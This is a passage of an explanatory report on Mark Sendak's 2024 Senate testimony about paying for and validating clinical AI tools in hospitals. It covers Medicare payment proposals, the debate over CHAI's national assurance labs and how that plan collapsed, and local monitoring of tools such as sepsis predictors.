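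Senator Grassley asked whether CMS could set a fair price for AI without wasting taxpayers' money. Sendak replied that CMS would need skilled staff and detailed data on how products perform in real use. He wanted CMS to favor products that produce value in the hospitals using them. Hospitals would regularly report how their tools perform, and CMS would adjust the payment to any hospital where a tool stopped producing value.

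He also proposed an advisory group of clinical, technical and business experts, patients and community members. It would work alongside the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress. He told Wyden that money for testing systems should be separate from payment for using a tool. This makes sense because one monitoring system can serve twenty tools. If Medicare paid only for individual tools, the payment for the first one a hospital bought would have to cover the whole system.

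Paying for local results is attractive in principle but would be difficult to run. Hospitals would report the numbers that determine their own payments, so CMS would have to check them. Small hospitals would have noisy results, as the silent trial example shows, and could lose money through bad luck. A payment cut would also take money from a struggling hospital just when it needed help to fix the tool.

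Sendak's broader complaint is about fee-for-service, in which insurers pay for each service a hospital or doctor provides. Patients who develop complications need more services, so errors and complications can be "a source of revenue," as he told Grassley. A hospital that pays for a tool to prevent them may also lose that revenue. Sendak, Gulamali and Balu looked at six areas in which AI can improve care and found only one that consistently makes money under fee-for-service: running the hospital more efficiently, for example by moving patients through the emergency department faster. Using AI to predict sepsis or surgical complications can lose money.

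Duke avoided this problem with some of its early tools by using them in an accountable care organization. This is a group of doctors and hospitals that can keep part of the savings if its Medicare patients cost less than expected and it meets quality targets, so it can earn money by preventing kidney failure. Duke built algorithms to find patients at risk of kidney failure, amputation and heart attack. Specialists review the highest-risk cases and send advice to the patients' primary care doctors, and the organization pays for the specialists' time and the technology. Sendak said this arrangement had lasted more than eight years, which suggests that Duke finds it worthwhile, but he gave no figures for money saved or complications prevented.

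Besides payment, public reporting of sepsis results can also push a hospital toward prevention. Such reporting helped shape Sepsis Watch, and it costs Medicare much less than a new payment system.

Peter Shen, the witness for Siemens Healthineers, instead asked CMS to pay separately for clinical AI for five years, at rates based on costs that manufacturers report. He argued that predictable payment would encourage hospitals to adopt these tools and give CMS the data to judge their value. He has a point, since nobody can measure a tool's value if no hospital can afford to try it. But manufacturers would have little reason to report low costs, and Medicare could spend five years paying for products that don't help. *Why AI is good for our health but may hurt our wallets* (2024) argues that the current approach to regulating and paying for AI encourages uses that are likely to raise the total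 cost of care. Siemens's plan would also cover only FDA-cleared products, which would exclude Sepsis Watch.

Ziad Obermeyer, a Berkeley physician, offered a plan that may be the most workable. CMS would announce in advance what it will pay for a tool that does a certain job, basing the price on the tool's benefit to patients and the costs it avoids. To qualify, the tool would have to perform well on independent data, including across racial groups and regions. CMS wouldn't need to calculate a rate for every hospital. It could still use Sendak's local data to catch failures and, as Sendak suggested, fund the testing systems separately.

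CMS has since moved only partway toward what Sendak asked for. According to Gulamali and colleagues, by October 2025 hospitals could bill for certain AI tools through billing codes and new technology add-on payments, which top up Medicare's usual payment for a hospital stay. Bayesian Health's newly cleared sepsis tool can qualify for an add-on. The add-on payments are temporary and depend on what the technology costs, so they are closer to Siemens's request than to Sendak's. Hospitals don't have to show that a tool works for their own patients to receive them, and the payments don't fund shared infrastructure.

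### From public funding to a private company

Sendak came to expect less from the federal government. In May 2025 he told Guelich that, in the current political environment, "things are going to end up at the state level." Later that year, Gulamali and colleagues called on both federal and state governments to fund hub-and-spoke networks. In a June 2026 interview, Sendak told Cowan and Co Ting Keh that the Partnership's best practices and community "weren't enough," but he did not mention federal funding.

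By then he was selling a commercial alternative. Vega's main product is an infrastructure platform, according to CAP Today's *Company increases access to AI innovations developed by health care professionals* (2026). It closely resembles the technology he asked Congress to fund in 2024.

Sendak made this argument well before he had Vega to sell. The product launched 20 months after the hearing and more than three years after a May 2022 article he wrote for the health news site STAT with Suresh Balu of Duke and the law professor Nicholson Price. The article described a market failure in health AI. As Sendak, Gulamali and Balu restate it, hospitals have incentives to use their record vendor's AI, which often performs poorly. Better tools can't easily spread because each hospital has to pay to connect them to its own systems.

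So the company doesn't explain his views, although he already had some connection to the market in 2024, when companies were selling Duke's algorithms. He now has a direct interest, because a Medicare rule that required monitoring would give hospitals a reason to buy Vega's platform, and public grants could help them pay for it. But a free public service might compete with it.

Vega may well serve some community hospitals better than the Partnership could, because it can hire people and stay involved after the sale. But it charges a subscription, and many of the hospitals he described to the Senate had no money to spare. They would still need the public funding he asked for.

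## Does he support national assurance labs, and who disagrees with him?

Sendak supports outside testing of AI tools as a first check, but he doesn't think it can replace testing in each hospital. He also opposes giving central testers control over the market. He never used the term "assurance lab" in his Senate testimony or answers. Most people who wanted the labs also wanted local testing, so they differ from him mainly over what public money should pay for and how much power an outside tester should have.

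### What the labs would have done

The proposal came from *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024), which the medical journal JAMA published online seven weeks before the hearing. Its nine authors included Michael Pencina of Duke and two federal officials, Troy Tazbaz of the FDA and Micky Tripathi, who then led ONC. Another author, Brian Anderson, soon became chief executive of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies that promoted the labs.

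The paper argued that the country had plenty of advice on evaluating AI but no public, nationwide way to apply it. Researchers had published more than 200 recommendations for reporting a model's performance, and each study used different criteria, which made products hard to compare. The paper raised particular concern about tools outside regulation, such as some that detect disease early, handle billing or schedule patients, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Calls for Development of Assurance*. The labs would help clinicians judge a tool whether it came from their record vendor, another company or their own hospital.

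A lab could test a company's sepsis predictor on patient records the company had never used, measuring its accuracy overall and for different groups of patients. The lab could also study how staff use the tool and simulate what would happen if a hospital with a limited number of nurses acted on its scores. After the sale, the lab could monitor the tool's performance. The results would go into a public national registry.

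The authors considered other arrangements, including government labs, commercial labs and a lab at each hospital, and suggested starting with a few labs that tried different approaches. Halamka and Cerrato argue in *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* against leaving everything to individual hospitals, because small ones can't match the resources of large academic centers.

Ten months later, about 80 people from CHAI's member organizations met in Las Vegas and were still debating who the labs' main customers would be and who would pay. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs* describes the difficulties. A developer that pays for a test may expect approval in return, and it will probably add the cost to its price. If hospitals pay, the richest will get the best testing. Some of the labs' likely hosts were academic centers that build their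 own AI tools, so a lab might examine a competitor's product and learn its secrets.

### His case against central testing

Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, a gastroenterologist, asked the witnesses who should validate health AI. He leaned toward specialty societies, such as the American College of Cardiology, because they know the subject. Mello doubted that the societies could do this and suggested assurance labs. Sendak then said that third-party testing on stored data was "necessary but not sufficient" and that every health care organization had to be able to govern AI locally.

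"That seems impossible," Cassidy replied. Sendak had only said that these organizations locally govern the quality of care when Cassidy told him that a small rural hospital "isn't going to do it" and turned to the next witness.

Sendak made the full argument in his written answer to Senator Thune, in the Senate Finance Committee record. He said each hospital has to test an AI tool and keep monitoring it, because the tool's performance depends on the hospital's computer systems, staff routines, patients and the diseases common in its area, and can change over time. Central testing "does not scale," he argued, because there are thousands of hospitals and the number of AI products is growing exponentially. Many experienced hospitals trying tools in parallel would learn faster what works. Developers of niche products would also have several ways into the market, whereas tight central control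 would "slow and stifle innovation."

The first part of this argument is sound, because a lab using national data could easily miss the kind of variation that Sepsis Watch showed between emergency departments in Ohio.

The claim that central testing doesn't scale is weaker. If 6,000 hospitals want to use the same 100 tools, a lab can test each tool once, for a total of 100 tests, while the hospitals would need 600,000 tests to check every tool locally. Central testing fails to scale only if the lab has to repeat its work for each hospital's circumstances. It would make sense for a lab to weed out bad tools for everyone and for hospitals to test the ones that pass. That fits Sendak's phrase "necessary but not sufficient," but he didn't say who should run the first test or pay for it.

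His worry about market access applies only partly to the JAMA proposal. Shah and his co-authors wanted reports and a registry, not a license to sell, and CHAI planned a network of labs rather than one. Still, a voluntary test can become compulsory in practice. In the 2024 NIH Collaboratory podcast *Public-Private Partnerships in the Trustworthy Health AI Ecosystem*, Anderson said hospitals' AI committees, on their lawyers' advice, were demanding independent validation from vendors because hospitals could now face federal action over discriminatory algorithms. A startup that couldn't afford the test might lose those customers.

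Anderson also made a good argument for the labs. He called relying only on local validation "narrow-minded and shortsighted," because a hospital would have to buy a tool and pay to configure it before finding out whether it worked. Few small hospitals could afford to buy a tool that turned out not to work. Anderson didn't mention Sendak, and he wanted local testing as well. Pencina, in the same podcast, pointed out that nobody sells a hospital a stent and tells it to work out for itself whether the stent is safe.

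Robert Califf, who led the FDA under President Biden, supported the labs but agreed with Sendak about local testing. He said that hospitals need to validate AI "in the situation in which it's being used," according to Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024).

Sendak does see a role for third parties. He told Senator Wyden that they could assess whether hospitals follow good practice and help audit hospitals' tools. He also wanted a third party to collect hospitals' reports of significant changes in a tool's performance. Collecting these reports might be the most useful role, because it could catch problems that no test before sale can find. If six hospitals reported that a sepsis model had deteriorated after an update, every other hospital using it could check its own results. However, Sendak didn't say who would run these bodies, and an auditor that a hospital chooses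 and pays has some reason to be lenient.

### Could a rural hospital do it?

Sendak partly agreed with Cassidy's point about rural hospitals. Earlier in the hearing, he told Senator Carper that Duke's team of engineers and data scientists worked well but was "not an investment that every organization can or should make."

His solution was the network of experienced hubs. An analyst at a hub could run a sepsis predictor on a rural hospital's records, and a local committee could decide whether the results were good enough. Local governance would mean that the hospital kept the decision while much of the technical work was done elsewhere, which is a much more realistic demand than the one Cassidy rejected.

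The approach was also largely untested. The Partnership's Practice Network hadn't launched when Sendak testified, and it was still tiny 15 months later. The medical networks he cited as models mostly spread advice about treating patients. To monitor software, a hub also needs legal access to another hospital's records, a reliable data feed and staff who respond when the software's performance drops. Sendak didn't estimate what this would cost or how many hospitals one hub could serve.

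A hub that tests tools for 50 hospitals would also resemble an assurance lab. It would have the advantage of using those hospitals' own data but could have the same conflicts of interest. If Duke were a hub, for example, it might advise a small hospital on whether to buy a sepsis tool that Duke had licensed to a company.

Some CHAI members had similar ideas. At the Las Vegas meeting, one suggested that large health systems could help small clinics monitor their algorithms. Another proposed that about ten large systems do the initial validation and report the results to everyone else. That would save money, but it could miss problems that affect mainly rural patients.

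### Who should check a tool, and where?

The other witnesses and senators disagreed partly because they had different products in mind. Two Trump administration officials, Deputy Health Secretary Jim O'Neill and FDA Commissioner Marty Makary, later joined the debate.

| Who | Their answer | Where Sendak agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Mello | Labs do technical tests, and hospitals review how staff will use the tool | On the need for both kinds of check, though he asked Congress to fund hubs instead of labs |
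| Obermeyer | A third party tests the tool on data its developer has never used | Such a test is necessary |
| Siemens | FDA reviews the medical devices it regulates | Regulation shouldn't stifle innovation |
| Wyden | Companies and health systems check for bias under a legal duty | Congress can require checks for high-risk uses |
| Warren | CMS verifies insurers' tools before they use them in coverage decisions | He didn't discuss insurers' tools |
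| O'Neill and Makary | No private group acts as a government-backed regulator | No central body should control market access |

Mello's position is closest to Sendak's. Her plan is clearer about how a hospital would get evidence before buying a tool, while his does more to help a hospital run a tool it has already bought.

Obermeyer compared his plan for clear labels and independent tests to the way FDA regulates drugs, and argued that neither buyers nor regulators need to examine an algorithm's inputs. These checks would have caught the algorithm he studied, which predicted patients' health care costs but was used by hospitals to judge patients' needs. They probably wouldn't have prevented the failed transfer of Sepsis Watch, if Sendak is right that the technology wasn't to blame. Obermeyer has an interest in outside testing because he co-founded Dandelion Health, a company that evaluates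 algorithms on its own data. He told the senators about the company and said the service was free, with support from two foundations.

Peter Shen of Siemens told Cassidy that FDA's existing framework was sufficient for the AI it regulates. His claim doesn't address the many hospital tools that FDA doesn't regulate, and FDA clearance can't show how a device will perform in every hospital. But Siemens and Sendak both saw a role for the American College of Radiology in helping buyers. Siemens publishes details of its training data through one of the college's programs, and Sendak cited the college's database of FDA-cleared products as a useful example.

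Wyden thought the federal rules then on offer didn't go far enough. His Algorithmic Accountability Act would make health systems regularly assess whether their tools work as intended and whether they perpetuate bias. Sendak wanted similar assessments and funding to help pay for them. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts went further on insurance. She wanted CMS to ban algorithms from Medicare Advantage coverage decisions until it could verify that they followed Medicare's rules. She was right to treat insurers differently. An insurer can profit when its algorithm wrongly denies care, so leaving it to check its own tool would be a poor safeguard.

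Sendak's approach could also appeal to Republicans. Mike Crapo of Idaho, the committee's senior Republican, warned against top-down rules and wanted agencies to expand technical assistance, particularly for poorer and rural providers. That is very close to what Sendak asked for, although Crapo didn't promise to fund it.

### What became of the labs

The Biden administration backed the labs early. When CHAI became a nonprofit in March 2024, Tripathi and Tazbaz joined its board as nonvoting members. CHAI expected to have about 30 labs that year, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*.

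Duke, then Sendak's employer, was a founding member of CHAI, and Duke Health's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit* named Duke as one of the places that would host a lab. Pencina was CHAI's chief operating officer and the director of Duke AI Health, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The future of health AI*. Sendak was therefore not promoting his employer's project when he argued against central testing, but he had a stake in the alternative because the Partnership he co-led was building a hub-and-spoke program.

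Startups and their investors told Reader (2024) that the labs could unfairly benefit the organizations running them. In June 2024, Republican lawmakers wrote to FDA with similar concerns about the large technology companies in CHAI and asked what role FDA was playing. Tripathi and Tazbaz left the board the next month. The administration kept promoting the idea. In September, Deputy Health Secretary Andrea Palm announced that it would launch a national network of labs, but Anderson said he didn't know what she meant.

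Anderson later said in Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* that the plan collapsed in early 2025. He recalled a conversation with one of the country's best-resourced hospitals, which was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. He decided that CHAI had been wrong to focus on testing before purchase, because its members were more interested in monitoring the tools after they went into use.

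CHAI didn't announce the change until June 2025, when it began recommending companies that sell software for governing AI. The month before, it had certified a partnership between the company BeeKeeperAI and two medical schools to test heart failure models. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* reported that the partnership could test a model on nationally representative data but couldn't provide local validation for health systems. CHAI added to the confusion in June, when Anderson told members that the labs were "not dead." Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* still credited CHAI with two certified labs.

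In October 2025, O'Neill and Makary published an opinion article accusing CHAI of trying to act as a "quasi-regulatory" body. They said the health department wouldn't let any private group act as a regulator with implicit government backing and wouldn't make taxpayers fund assurance labs. Microsoft and Amazon left CHAI after the article appeared. Sendak shares the officials' dislike of gatekeepers, but their objection also applies to his suggestion that Medicare could require hospitals to adopt the Partnership's guardrails.

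CHAI continued as a source of standards, training and vetted partners. In slides from January 2026, it offered governance platforms, monitoring, help with local validation and some model testing. By February it was rebranding its partner program and had told companies to stop calling themselves CHAI-certified. It also works with the Joint Commission. Anderson insists that CHAI is neither a regulator nor a gatekeeper. The American Heart Association and Dandelion Health have been developing a smaller testing lab for AI tools that predict heart disease and related conditions.

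### Was Sendak right?

Sendak doesn't appear to have commented publicly on CHAI or the end of its labs. He and Anderson are both in the speaker biographies for the Alliance for Health Policy's *2024 Signature Series Public Congressional Briefing* (2024), so they probably had a chance to discuss the subject.

CHAI's change of direction supports part of Sendak's argument. Its members wanted help with tools they were already using, and its first certified testing partnership couldn't determine how a model would perform on a particular hospital's patients. A year earlier, Sendak had stressed the need for both this kind of help and local testing.

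But the labs' supporters also hadn't settled who would pay or how to handle conflicts of interest, and the 2024 election removed the officials who had promoted the labs. O'Neill and Makary attacked the labs months after the collapse, so their attack can't explain it. The network never operated near its planned size, so nobody found out whether central testing could scale.

Anderson's story about the well-resourced hospital is also a problem for Sendak. If a rich hospital struggles to pay for overseeing a handful of models, a rural one could not afford to do it alone. Local governance will work for most hospitals only if hubs or better software make it far cheaper.
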